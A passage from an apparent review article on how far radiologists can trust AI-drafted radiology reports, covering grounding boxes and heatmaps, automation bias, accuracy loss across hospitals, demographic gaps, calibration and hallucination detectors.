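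A model can mark a plausible region for a false finding. Mall and colleagues gave Harrison.Rad 1.5 an artificial X-ray of a chest with an apple in it. The model reported a breast prosthesis and repeated that answer when challenged. Its heatmap was centred on the apple, where a reader would look for a prosthesis. A clinical equivalent would be a model calling a skin fold a pneumothorax. The box would contain a real line, and the radiologist would have to decide what the line was.

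On chest X-rays from MS-CXR, Mall and colleagues likewise found that the highlighted region was right in 90.2% of cases but the answer was right in only 61.2%, so at least 29% of cases combined a well-placed heatmap with a wrong answer. They take this as evidence that the model really uses the image. They may be right, but a heatmap could also land in the right region because the question named a finding that usually occurs there. Either way, a radiologist can't infer from a well-placed heatmap that the answer is correct.

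A model cannot mark a finding it missed. When a thoracic radiologist reviewed 20 of MAIRA-2's reports for Bannur and colleagues, 15 of the 25 corrections were for omissions. Boxes would not have helped with any of those 15, and marking other findings may even suggest that someone has already searched the rest of the image.

### Does the mark show what produced the sentence?

A box does not prove why the model wrote a sentence. MAIRA-2 finishes the sentence before it outputs the box's coordinates, so the coordinates cannot have prompted the sentence. Both may still depend on the same features of the image, but training rewards the model only for matching the radiologist's text and boxes. For example, a model that reports a pneumothorax because it detected a chest drain could still put the box at the top of the lung, where pneumothoraces often are, and the radiologist could not tell from the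 box that the model had relied on the drain.

MedGrounder's boxes can't explain the draft, because MedGrounder has no access to the model that wrote it. That independence could make it useful as a check, with the software flagging any sentence for which MedGrounder finds no matching region. But its 89.7% success rate at withholding boxes was measured on sentences that don't call for one, such as "no pneumothorax". Developers would need to measure how often it withholds a box for "large right pneumothorax" when the lung is normal.

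Heatmaps are the marked regions most likely to reflect the model's workings, because software computes them from the same signals that produced the answer. But Mall and colleagues warn that heatmaps show which regions influenced the answer and do not outline disease. They therefore score heatmaps by whether they fall on the right area, not by IoU. They also compute several kinds of heatmap because they consider agreement between methods more trustworthy than any single method.

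Covering parts of the image, as in *SHOVIR*, is a more direct test. If an evaluator covers the boxed region and the model still reports the effusion, the box did not contain all the evidence the model was using. The evaluator should also cover a region of the same size elsewhere, in case covering any patch disrupts the model. A radiologist can't run this test on every patient, so it has to be done before a hospital relies on the marks.

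### How marks affect readers

Boxes are likely to help most when a finding is hard to locate from a written description. Bannur and colleagues cite interviews in which radiologists said they could usually find an abnormality from its description. They found it harder with small or overlapping findings, such as a small pneumothorax or a mass behind the heart, and with scans outside their specialty. Boxes could also help ward doctors and patients, who have less practice at reading scans. These are reasons to expect faster checking, but they don't show whether the checking is accurate.

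A 2022 experiment measured the speed and accuracy of 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, who each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes on the X-ray, and the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw an example. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

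Physicians with boxes also spent less time on the advice and agreed with it more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. This supports the claim that boxes save time, but some of that time seems to be saved by checking less. Because every physician saw one kind of explanation or the other, the experiment can't show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation.

A 2026 experiment on mammograms compared AI advice with and without marks, and its results favour marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The investigators altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. The categories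 came from a scale like BI-RADS, which grades how suspicious a mammogram is.

| Radiologists who followed altered advice | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the radiologist decided | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| AI shown after the radiologist decided | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice. The least experienced readers gained most when the AI's advice came first, and their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced readers followed about one in six altered recommendations when they had a heatmap.

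The heatmaps may not explain all of the improvement. The condition with heatmaps always came last, so by then the radiologists had seen every examination twice and had had a chance to learn that the AI made mistakes. The investigators also created the errors by altering the AI's advice. If the heatmaps came from the model's original output, they may have clashed with the altered advice. For example, a faint heatmap beside a high suspicion score would have been a useful warning. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the heatmap comes from the same mistake and is more likely to agree with it. AuntMinnieEurope also notes that the study took place at one centre, that half the examinations showed cancer, and that the error rate was far higher than in normal use. Pesapane himself concludes that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive".

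The most worrying results concern cancers that the AI did not mark. In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI while the investigators tracked their eyes. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised false alarms in another 14. For the missed cancers, median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also fixated less often and for less time in those cases, which suggests that sensitivity fell because they searched less when the AI marked nothing. The drop is large, but it is based on only 14 cases.

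False marks had a less predictable effect. In one false-alarm case illustrated in AuntMinnie, the AI drew three outlines with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them. Marks also take time to check. Cases with four or more took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none.

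Both 2026 experiments used mammograms and AI that did not write reports. A draft report might make the omission problem worse, since it can include the statement "no pneumothorax" where a detection model would only leave the lung unmarked. But a written statement also gives the radiologist a claim to check. To find out, investigators would need to give radiologists the same drafts with and without boxes, in random order, using the model's own errors. They should count the omissions radiologists catch separately from the false findings they catch, because boxes could easily help with one and hurt with the other.

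## Whether accuracy carries over to another hospital

The second premise is that a model stays accurate at the hospital that uses it. The main threat is distribution shift, which occurs when the hospital's patients, scanners or reporting habits differ from those in the training data. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that robustness to such shifts is still poorly tested. It adds that many influential evaluations use chest X-rays from a single institution and include few children and few patients from non-English-speaking or lower-income countries.

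### What differs between hospitals

The mix of patients affects how often a reported finding is true, even if the model reads each image equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model detects 90% of pneumothoraxes and raises a false alarm in 2% of patients without one. In an intensive care unit where 100 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, it reports 90 real ones and 18 false ones. In a clinic where 10 of 1,000 have one, it reports 9 real ones and about 20 false ones. A radiologist who learned to trust the model's drafts in intensive care would trust them too much in the clinic.

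The images differ too. Portable machines in intensive care usually take the X-ray from front to back, often with the patient lying down, which makes the heart look larger than on a standard standing X-ray. A model trained mostly on standing patients could report normal hearts as enlarged.

Intensive care patients also have more lines and tubes, which make X-rays harder to report. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested MAIRA-X on X-rays from Mayo Clinic, a large American health system. It reported the right number of lines and tubes for 94% of X-rays with none, 81% with one and 63% with three or more. A model might also mistake a new kind of implant for an older one if its training data didn't include the new one. Mall and colleagues concluded from their test with an apple on a chest X-ray that Harrison.Rad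 1.5 substitutes the closest concept it has learnt.

Hospitals also differ in how they write reports. In about 300,000 of Mayo's reports (roughly 10%), the findings were four words or fewer. Sharma and colleagues replaced these with a standard normal report that explicitly rules out pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Developers also often translate reports for training or testing. *An Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Lung Cancer Classification* describes a CT model from one Turkish centre, where every scan came from the same scanner model. Its English reports were translations, which tend to be more uniform than reports originally written in English, so the results don't show how well the model would match English-speaking radiologists.

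A model can pick up information about where an image came from. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) found that a simple classifier could recover this information from a model's internal representation of an X-ray, although the collection had no hospital labels and its folder structure served as a stand-in. If one hospital in the training data has sicker patients, a model could learn to report more disease on any image that resembles that hospital's, which would cause errors at other hospitals. Developers can't simply remove this information, because the method that removed the most also reduced accuracy the most.

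### How much accuracy models lose

Models that only label findings can fail badly on new data. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the model that did best on one public collection had a sensitivity of 0.1% on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. More typically, models kept their sensitivity but produced more false alarms. How much accuracy fell depended more on which two collections were involved than on the model's design, so a hospital can't avoid the problem by choosing a better design.

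A hospital can partly correct a labelling model by changing the cut-off at which the model reports a finding. Report-writing models have no such simple setting, because their cut-off is implicit in the probabilities they assign to words.

However, when report-writing models are tested at new hospitals, their scores for wording often fall more than their scores for clinical content. On patients from outside sites, the brain MRI model in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) kept 91% of its score for clinical content but only 79% of its BLEU score, which measures wording overlap. Similarly, *CliQ-RRG* (2026) reports that wording scores dropped moderately and clinical scores stayed fairly stable when its chest X-ray model was tested on data from 79 new sites without further training.

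Stable scores can be misleading, though. The MRI model also receives the patient's previous report, and it still scored 0.32 for clinical content with the scans blanked out, compared with 0.38 with them. A previous report from the new hospital supplies the local style and much of the content, so a model could keep most of its score while reading the scans less accurately. That probably didn't happen here, since the developers' separate measure of how much the images contributed was slightly higher at the outside sites.

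How well accuracy carries over also depends on the part of the report. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025), three public models scored 3 to 15 points lower on wording when tested on 1,300 outside cases, but 3 to 4 points higher on organ labels. Their scores for the impression, which contains the diagnosis, fell by 13 to 18 points. Every outside case had at least one confirmed abnormality, so a different mix of patients may explain some of the change.

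*Cross-Domain Chest Radiograph Report Generation Under Dataset Shift* (Sun, Jiang and Chen, 2026) reported much worse failures with an older type of model. The model was trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on 575 records from IU X-ray, a smaller public collection. Every report it wrote began with the same phrase describing normal findings. After changes to the training, only eight reports began that way, but 99% of all the reports were still exact duplicates of another report.

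They then swapped the roles of the two collections. The same training changes seemed to raise the score for findings from 0.07 to 0.17, but they lowered it once enlarged hearts were excluded. The labelling software had marked 393 of 401 reports as positive for an enlarged heart because of a repeated phrase that described a normal one. Across both directions, two medical trainees found major omissions in 12 to 15 of every 35 reports. The rates are weak evidence about newer models, although 66% of the IU X-ray reports by MedGemma 1.5 were also duplicates. Some repetition is reasonable, since two normal X-rays can share a report.

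Training on more varied data may help. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes UniRG-CXR, a Microsoft model trained on more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. The model beat earlier ones on IU X-ray and a private collection, both of which were left out of its training data. This is good evidence of better transfer, but even the best available model can still make too many errors at a new hospital.

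### The MAIRA-X study

Microsoft developed MAIRA-X with Mayo Clinic and trained it on Mayo's own data. Sharma and colleagues started with 3.1 million chest X-ray studies from 806,000 Mayo patients, taken between 2007 and 2023 on machines from 19 manufacturers. After cleaning the data, they trained the model on about 2.1 million studies. They then compared MAIRA-X with the public MAIRA-2 on 40,000 studies from other Mayo patients.

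MAIRA-X scored at least 10 points higher than MAIRA-2 on wording, on findings and on identifying types of lines and tubes. Sharma and colleagues concluded that MAIRA-2 does not generalise well to Mayo's data. Both models had trained on MIMIC-CXR, so their results on that dataset help to test this conclusion.

| Score | MAIRA-2, Boston | MAIRA-X, Boston | MAIRA-2, Mayo | MAIRA-X, Mayo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
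| ROUGE-L (wording) | 38.4 | 41.3 | 15.7 | 39.0 |
| CheXpert F1 (findings, macro-averaged) | 42.7 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 51.1 |
| RadFact precision | 52.5 | 61.0 | 49.0 | 67.4 |
| RadFact recall | 48.6 | 55.1 | 48.1 | 59.2 |

MAIRA-2's wording score fell by more than half at Mayo, while its clinical scores fell by five points or less. The small clinical drop may not mean the problem was mainly one of style, because Mayo's reports may be easier to match. MAIRA-X's clinical scores were higher there than in Boston. MAIRA-X led MAIRA-2 in RadFact precision by 8.5 points in Boston, where both models had trained, and by 18.4 points at Mayo, where only MAIRA-X had. The extra 10 points are a rough estimate of how much local training improved precision. The open models in the Seoul emergency study, *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, also had no local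 training.

Nine radiologists then reviewed reports on 600 studies from different patients, without knowing whether a radiologist or MAIRA-X had written each report. Half the studies matched the mix expected in intensive care, emergency and inpatient settings, and the other half had lines or tubes, including rare and misplaced ones. Two senior radiologists and one resident reviewed each report alongside the current X-ray and any earlier one. They marked an error as critical if the treating doctor needed to know about it and it could affect safety or care.

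| Share of reports | Original | MAIRA-X |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one omission | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one faulty sentence | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No change needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The differences in critical errors (p = 0.0057) and in reports that needed no change (p < 0.0001) are both unlikely to be due to chance. MAIRA-X's reports had critical errors about 1.5 times as often as the originals, and omissions about 1.6 times as often. The paper describes the critical error rates as "comparable", and its title refers to closing the gap between AI and radiologists. The title is fair if "closing" means narrowing, since the remaining gap is far smaller than in the Flamingo-CXR study.

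The paper also emphasises that 97.4% of MAIRA-X's sentences were acceptable, almost the same as the 97.7% for the original reports. That measure appears to cover only sentences that are in the report, so it would not count omissions, where MAIRA-X did noticeably worse.

The reviewers often disagreed, and only one of the three flagged more than 80% of the errors. The three most senior radiologists therefore rechecked every case where any reviewer had flagged a critical error. By majority vote, they confirmed critical errors in 1.2% of the original reports and 3.1% of MAIRA-X's. Both rates were lower than in the first review, but the ratio of MAIRA-X's rate to the original reports' rose from about 1.5 to 2.6. By the simple calculation used earlier, radiologists would need to correct about 35% of the faulty drafts to match the original reports using the first review's figures, and about 61%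 using the recheck's.

All 600 studies came from Mayo's Rochester campus in 2023. The patients were new to the model, but its training data covered the same health system and period. The Boston results don't test transfer to an unfamiliar hospital either, because Sharma and colleagues trained MAIRA-X further on Boston reports before testing it there. The study therefore supports the second premise for Mayo in 2023, and a hospital elsewhere would need its own evidence.

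### What local fine-tuning can and cannot fix

Fine-tuning on a hospital's own reports can teach a model the local style, and MAIRA-X's wording score suggests that this works well. Fine-tuning can also help with common findings, which appear thousands of times in the training data.

Rare findings are harder for a model to learn. Only 8.4% of the lines and tubes in Mayo's reports were misplaced. Sharma and colleagues doubled the weight of these cases in training, yet MAIRA-X's F1 for them was only 41, up from 24 for MAIRA-2. A smaller hospital with 50,000 past reports would have only ten examples of a dangerous finding that occurs once in 5,000 reports.

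Fine-tuning also passes on errors in the training reports, and 15% of Mayo's original reports in the reader study contained at least one error. Training can also make a model always omit a finding that radiologists only sometimes omit. Suppose radiologists mention small effusions in 40% of the patients who have them. A model that learns this frequency exactly, and always writes the most likely continuation, will leave them out every time.

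**Overfitting** is when a model learns peculiarities of its training data that don't hold for new cases. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning makes report-writing models overfit to stock phrases. Developers usually check for overfitting by testing on other patients from the same hospital, but this can't detect overfitting to the hospital itself, because the new scans come from the same scanners and the reports use the same phrases. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025), large gains on MIMIC-CXR or on a Stanford collection often came with losses on IU X-ray, whose reports have a different style.

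**Forgetting** is the loss of earlier abilities during further training. In an extreme example, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026, *FairLLaVA*) tried a training method meant to reduce differences between patient groups, and it produced a GREEN score of only 9, compared with 36 for the radiology model LLaVA-Rad. A hospital that fine-tunes a model may not mind if the model forgets another hospital's style, but it should check that the model still detects rare findings that are missing from the local data.

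**Leakage** occurs when information about the test cases gets into the training data, which makes a model look better than it is. This usually happens when the same patient appears in both sets. Mayo's patients had nearly four studies each on average. If developers assigned 80% of studies to training at random, then for a test study from a patient with four, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of the patient's other studies was in the training data. The model could then recognise an implant or scar and reproduce the wording of an earlier report. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by assigning whole patients to training or testing. Sun and colleagues could not confirm that they had separated patients in IU X-ray, because the collection has no reliable patient identifiers. Leakage can also occur when a model includes a component that someone else trained. Bouaziz and colleagues excluded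 one image encoder from their outside test because it had already been trained on the collection used for that test.

### Differences between groups of patients

A model's average accuracy can hold at a new hospital even if it is much less accurate for some patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which matches X-rays to descriptions of findings but does not write reports. On the Boston data, CheXzero was more likely to call an abnormal X-ray normal if the patient was a woman, Black or aged 18 to 40, and it made this error even more often for Black women. On a Spanish collection, miss rates for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. On 666 X-rays that radiologists had also read, the model's gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'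 gaps.

Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, so part of the gap may arise because a single cut-off suits some groups better than others. That would be easier to fix than an inability to detect the disease, but until it is fixed, these groups will still have more missed diagnoses.

Results for report-writing models are less consistent. Bhosale and colleagues found that LLaVA-Rad's GREEN scores on the Boston data differed between the best- and worst-scoring groups by 17 points for age, 8 for race and 2 for sex. Black patients almost always had the highest scores, and White patients, the largest group, never did. The CheXzero study measured something different, so its results don't necessarily conflict with these, although they seem to. GREEN measures agreement with the original report, so a group with simpler X-rays can score well even if the model misses serious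 disease more often in that group. A hospital should therefore ask for miss rates by group as well as overall scores.

Attempts to reduce these gaps have had mixed results. Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, found that fine-tuning made models more accurate but did not remove the differences between groups. Bhosale and colleagues' method penalises a model if its internal representation reveals the patient's age, sex or race. Compared with LLaVA-Rad, it cut the age gap in RadGraph F1 from 20 points to 6 with little loss of overall quality, but the race gap in GREEN rose from 8 points to 10. A model can also have a small gap because it does badly for everyone, as did Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with a race gap of only 2 points.

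Some newer models appear to perform more evenly across patient groups. Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable drop for any sex, age or racial group with UniRG-CXR on the Stanford collection, although the model had been trained on other patients from that collection. In the MAIRA-X reader study, scores for the AI reports did not differ detectably by race, but they did differ by age, sex, body mass index and scanner manufacturer. Scores for the original reports differed only by age and manufacturer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the sex difference arose because 57% of the patients in the harder half of the study were men. This explanation is doubtful because the original reports covered the same patients and their scores showed no such difference.

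Bias can also enter through text. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each diagnosed 286 teaching cases, with every case presented under eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy was significantly lower for one racial group in ten instances, and in four of them that group was Black patients. This is weak evidence that the models are less accurate for Black patients in particular, because if the ten instances were spread at random among four groups, any given group would have four or more about 22% of the time. All three models now have successors, but hospitals could use the same method to check whether the race or sex stated in a patient's record changes a draft report.

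### When the site, the patients or the model changes

At a new site, the second premise requires measuring clinically significant errors again on that hospital's own cases. The cases should come from all its scanners and wards. Miss rates should be measured separately for dangerous findings and for groups of patients, which can take thousands of cases. Public collections are useful for a first check but can't replace local cases. Fan and colleagues tested their model on 4,168 IU X-ray records without training on any of them, but their test at a Chinese hospital had only 22 examinations. If a hospital fine-tunes the model, it should test the result on patients whose reports were not used in training, preferably from a later period.

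When only the mix of patients changes, a hospital may be able to estimate the new error rate from the rates it already has for each group. Suppose 3% of drafts for outpatients and 8% of drafts for intensive care patients contain a critical error. If intensive care grows from 10% to 40% of the workload, and outpatients make up the rest, the overall rate rises from 3.5% to 5%. For patients the model has not been tested on, such as children, the hospital has no rate to use and needs a new test.

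A new version of the model needs to be tested on the same cases as the old one and compared with it case by case. An update might correct 40 faulty drafts in 1,000 and introduce errors into 25 that were fine before. There would be 15 fewer faulty drafts overall, but the update could still be unacceptable if the new errors included missed pneumothoraxes. A larger system isn't always better, either. Mall and colleagues report that Harrison.Rad 1.5+ did not improve on Harrison.Rad 1.5 in every test.

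Changes to the surrounding software can matter as much as a new model. Sun and colleagues found that MedGemma 1.5 produced blank reports on their graphics cards when they stored its numbers in a 16-bit format, so they had to use 32 bits. Other failures may be harder to notice than a blank report. When Mayo changed its electronic record system, the layout of its reports changed too. MAIRA-X uses the previous report as an input, so a similar change could affect its drafts even if the model itself had not changed, and the hospital would need to repeat its tests.

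## Confidence and warning signals: knowing which reports to doubt

Tests on a hospital's own cases measure the model's error rate, but they don't show which new drafts are wrong. A signal that flagged doubtful drafts would help radiologists notice the remaining errors, as the third premise requires.

The wording of a draft report does not show how confident the model is. Software that always picks the most likely continuation will write "no pneumothorax" in the same way whether that phrase had a probability of 51% or 99%. Hedges such as "possible" are little better, because the model learned them from reports in which radiologists expressed their own doubts about other patients. The software does compute word probabilities, but these are hard to use. "Small effusion" and "slight effusion" split the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even if the model would report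 the effusion every time. In *RadFlag*, Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is why warning scores based on word probabilities failed in their tests.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives 100 statements a confidence of 80%, about 80 of them are true. To measure calibration error, researchers group outputs by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

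Simply asking a model for its confidence works badly. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, had a small version of MedGemma write chest X-ray findings and rate its confidence in each report from 0 to 10. They compared the ratings with the reports' GREEN scores. The calibration error was 0.64, and the model was extremely overconfident. They then trained it with a reward that is highest when the stated confidence p equals the report's score s:

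reward = s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)

If s is 0.6, stating a confidence of 0.6 scores −0.67 and stating 0.9 scores −0.98, so overconfidence lowers the score. Training cut the calibration error to 0.11. On IU X-ray, which was not in the training data, the error was 0.03, compared with 0.31 for the untrained version.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores will pick out the bad drafts. If 75% of a model's drafts are acceptable and it gives every draft a confidence of 75%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't show which drafts are bad. How well a score separates good from bad is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad output gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. When three raters judged 50 of the trained model's reports, its confidence separated fully acceptable reports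 from the others with an AUROC of only 0.61. The paper describes the scores as well aligned with clinicians' judgment, which seems to overstate this result.

Abstention means withholding a model's output when it seems unreliable. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish two error rates for a system that abstains. Suppose it receives 1,000 scans, releases draft reports for 100 of them and leaves the rest to radiologists. If 20 of those drafts are wrong, the error rate is 2% of all scans but 20% of released drafts, and a doctor who receives a draft needs the second rate.

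Software could also delete only the doubtful sentences in a report. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept only sentences with a confidence of at least 8, the share supported by the original report rose from 42% to 56%, but this removed two thirds of the sentences. They recommend flagging doubtful sentences instead, which seems right because deleting a true finding creates an omission.

### What a flag is worth

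Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a clinically significant error, and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

| | Error | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 760 | 770 |

Only 17% of the flagged drafts contain an error, so the radiologist should treat a flag as a reason to look again, not to delete anything. It is probably safest to read the scan afresh before returning to the draft, and to check the patient's record if the doubtful statement is about an earlier scan or a phone call.

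In the unflagged group, 1.3% of drafts contain an error, compared with 5% overall. Radiologists still need to read these 770 drafts in full, because a hospital that issued them without review would send out all ten errors, and all ten could be missed pneumothoraxes. Checking this group less carefully could also cancel the benefit of the flags. Suppose radiologists would catch 40 of the 50 errors without a detector. If they use one and catch 36 of the 40 flagged errors but, through less careful checking, only four of the ten unflagged ones, the total is still 40.

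### Detectors that use the model's internal states

While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each piece of text. In *ReXTrust*, Hardy, Kim and Rajpurkar (2024) trained a small network to estimate from these numbers whether a claim is a hallucination. They split drafts by the MedVersa model into single claims, such as "there is pneumonia", and took the hidden states for each claim from a middle layer. To create the training labels, they used GPT-4o to compare each claim with the radiologist's original report and label it a hallucination if the report did not fully support it.

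ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.875 overall and 0.896 on clinically significant findings when tested on 424 studies from patients who were not in the training data. On the same claims, RadFlag, described below, reached 0.800. A score based on word probabilities reached 0.736, so word probabilities can be of some use.

If the risk scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.875 corresponds to about 79% sensitivity and specificity, close to the example above. But ReXTrust scores individual claims rather than whole reports. If specificity is 80% per claim and flags are independent, a draft with ten correct claims has an 89% chance of at least one false flag. ReXTrust also did worse on some dangerous findings. Among the claims with the most decisive scores, its F1 was 0.84 for pleural effusion, 0.62 for pneumothorax and 0.58 for tubes.

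Those results come from one drafting model and one collection of X-rays. The approach has since done well outside radiology. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), ReXTrust had an AUROC of 0.905 on answers from LLaVA-Med-7B, while the next best method had 0.763. But hidden states differ between models, so each drafting model needs its own detector, and updating the model may require training a new one.

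A trained detector can also fail on a new dataset, even when the model stays the same. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) tested this with text-only medical models. For BioMistral-7B, a detector trained on a set of questions about research papers scored 0.95 on that set and 0.47 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) advises developers to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. A hospital should use its own data for the test.

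Hospitals also need access to the hidden states, or a developer who turns them into a score. Mall and colleagues do this for Harrison.Rad 1.5, using signals such as how widely the model's attention is spread. They warn that the score is not yet calibrated. The score was about 0.8 in their ordinary cases and fell to 0.76 for a question about Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand, which the model answered correctly. Yet confidence was high when the model reported the apple in the chest as a breast prosthesis. The company's system is meant to reject such unfamiliar images before the model reports on them.

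### Comparing repeated drafts

Anyone who can run a model several times can check whether its statements change between runs. RadFlag first has the model draft a report at a low temperature, so it mostly picks the most likely words. The model then writes ten more reports on the same scan at a higher temperature, which makes the text more varied. GPT-4 counts how many of the ten at least partly support each sentence of the draft. For MedVersa, RadFlag flags any sentence that fewer than six of the reports support.

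Zhang and colleagues tested RadFlag on 208 chest X-rays. It caught only 28% of the hallucinated sentences, but it seldom flagged true ones, and 73% of its flags were right. It caught 54 of 141 hallucinations about devices, but only 9 of 72 about the pleura, the category that includes pneumothorax. (These counts assume that two column headings in the paper's appendix are swapped, because the totals only fit that way.) The 57 drafts with at least two flags averaged 4.2 hallucinations each. The other 151 still averaged 1.9, so a radiologist could not have trusted them.

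Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied a similar idea to questions about medical images. They asked GPT-4o, now long out of date, each question 15 times and grouped answers that had the same meaning. If P is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −P × log₁₀(P) over all the groups. It is 0 when all 15 answers agree and 1.18 when all differ. The researchers discarded questions with an entropy above 0.3. This threshold is fairly lenient, because a question whose answers split nine to six has an entropy of 0.29 and is kept.

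GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all 706 questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained after filtering. Much of this gain came from dropping hard questions. In the larger of the two datasets, the filter removed 114 of the 125 questions about abnormalities, which GPT-4o usually got wrong, and kept most of the easy ones about the type of scan. If accuracy on each type of question had stayed the same, this change in the mix of questions would have raised accuracy in this dataset from 59% to about 73%; it actually rose to 79%. GPT-4o answered 36% of the 11 remaining abnormality questions correctly.

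The main weakness of comparing drafts is that a model can make the same mistake every time. If a model mistook a skin fold for a pneumothorax in 90% of runs, RadFlag would flag the false finding only about once in 600 attempts. It would never flag a model that wrote the same normal report for every patient. In the endoscopy benchmark, one model answered "colon" in 8 of 10 runs for an image of the cecum, the pouch where the colon begins. For another model, Lingshu-32B, a consistency method gave wrong answers lower risk scores than right ones.

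Recent tests by other teams suggest that this matters in practice. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) compared methods across 16 combinations of models and medical image questions. RadFlag's AUROC averaged 0.578, and that of semantic entropy, which is closely related to Wienholt and colleagues' method, averaged 0.574. The paper's own method scored highest, at 0.679. RadFlag was designed for reports, which makes this a difficult test for it, but its score is still far below 0.800.

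Results for yes-or-no questions are more encouraging. A one-word answer avoids the problem of competing phrases. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a single run of MedGemma to predict which answers would change if they reworded the question. AUROC was 0.82 both on the familiar Boston X-rays and on PadChest, an unfamiliar Spanish collection. But this AUROC measures how well the method predicts unstable answers, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

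### Checking the text with rules or a second model

Fixed rules can catch some errors that comparing the report with the scan would miss. For example, software could flag the word "unchanged" when the model received no earlier scan or report, or flag a statement that someone phoned the ward when the record shows no call. These rules would catch such errors even if the model made them every time.

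Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested rules and a second model as checks on a related task. Six AI agents filled in radiology records for 48 invented cases, entering details such as whether a doctor had been told about a finding. Most cases also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. Eleven rules checked each entry before the software saved it, for example by confirming that the cited source existed and was current. In another condition, a language model also compared the entry with the source documents.

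| Safeguard | Runs with a high-severity error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Rules | 16.7% |
| Rules and a second model | 13.2% |

The drop in errors from rules alone could be due to chance, but the drop of about a third from both together probably wasn't. Only 32% of the entries they blocked were wrong, so a radiologist who had to review each one would face many needless interruptions. Replacing the second model with a larger one for two of the agents did not reduce errors further.

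The agents worked only with text, so the study doesn't show how well such checks would work on reports drafted from scans. A text-only checker can detect that a report names the left lung in one place and the right in another, but it can't determine which side the pneumothorax is on. A checker that also receives the image could, but it may share the drafting model's mistakes if it was trained on similar reports.

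### Conformal methods and what they guarantee

The methods described so far give a score, and someone has to choose a cut-off. Conformal methods set the cut-off using past cases so that a stated error limit holds. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses a conformal method to decide which drafts to release.

1. The hospital collects scans with radiologists' reports that the drafting model was not trained on, and defines what makes a draft acceptable.
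2. It uses some of these cases to train a predictor of acceptability, based on signals such as how similar repeated drafts are. The rest are the calibration cases.
3. For each new draft, software counts the unacceptable calibration drafts that scored at least as high. It adds 1 and divides by the number of calibration cases plus 1. The result, p, is small if bad drafts rarely score so well.
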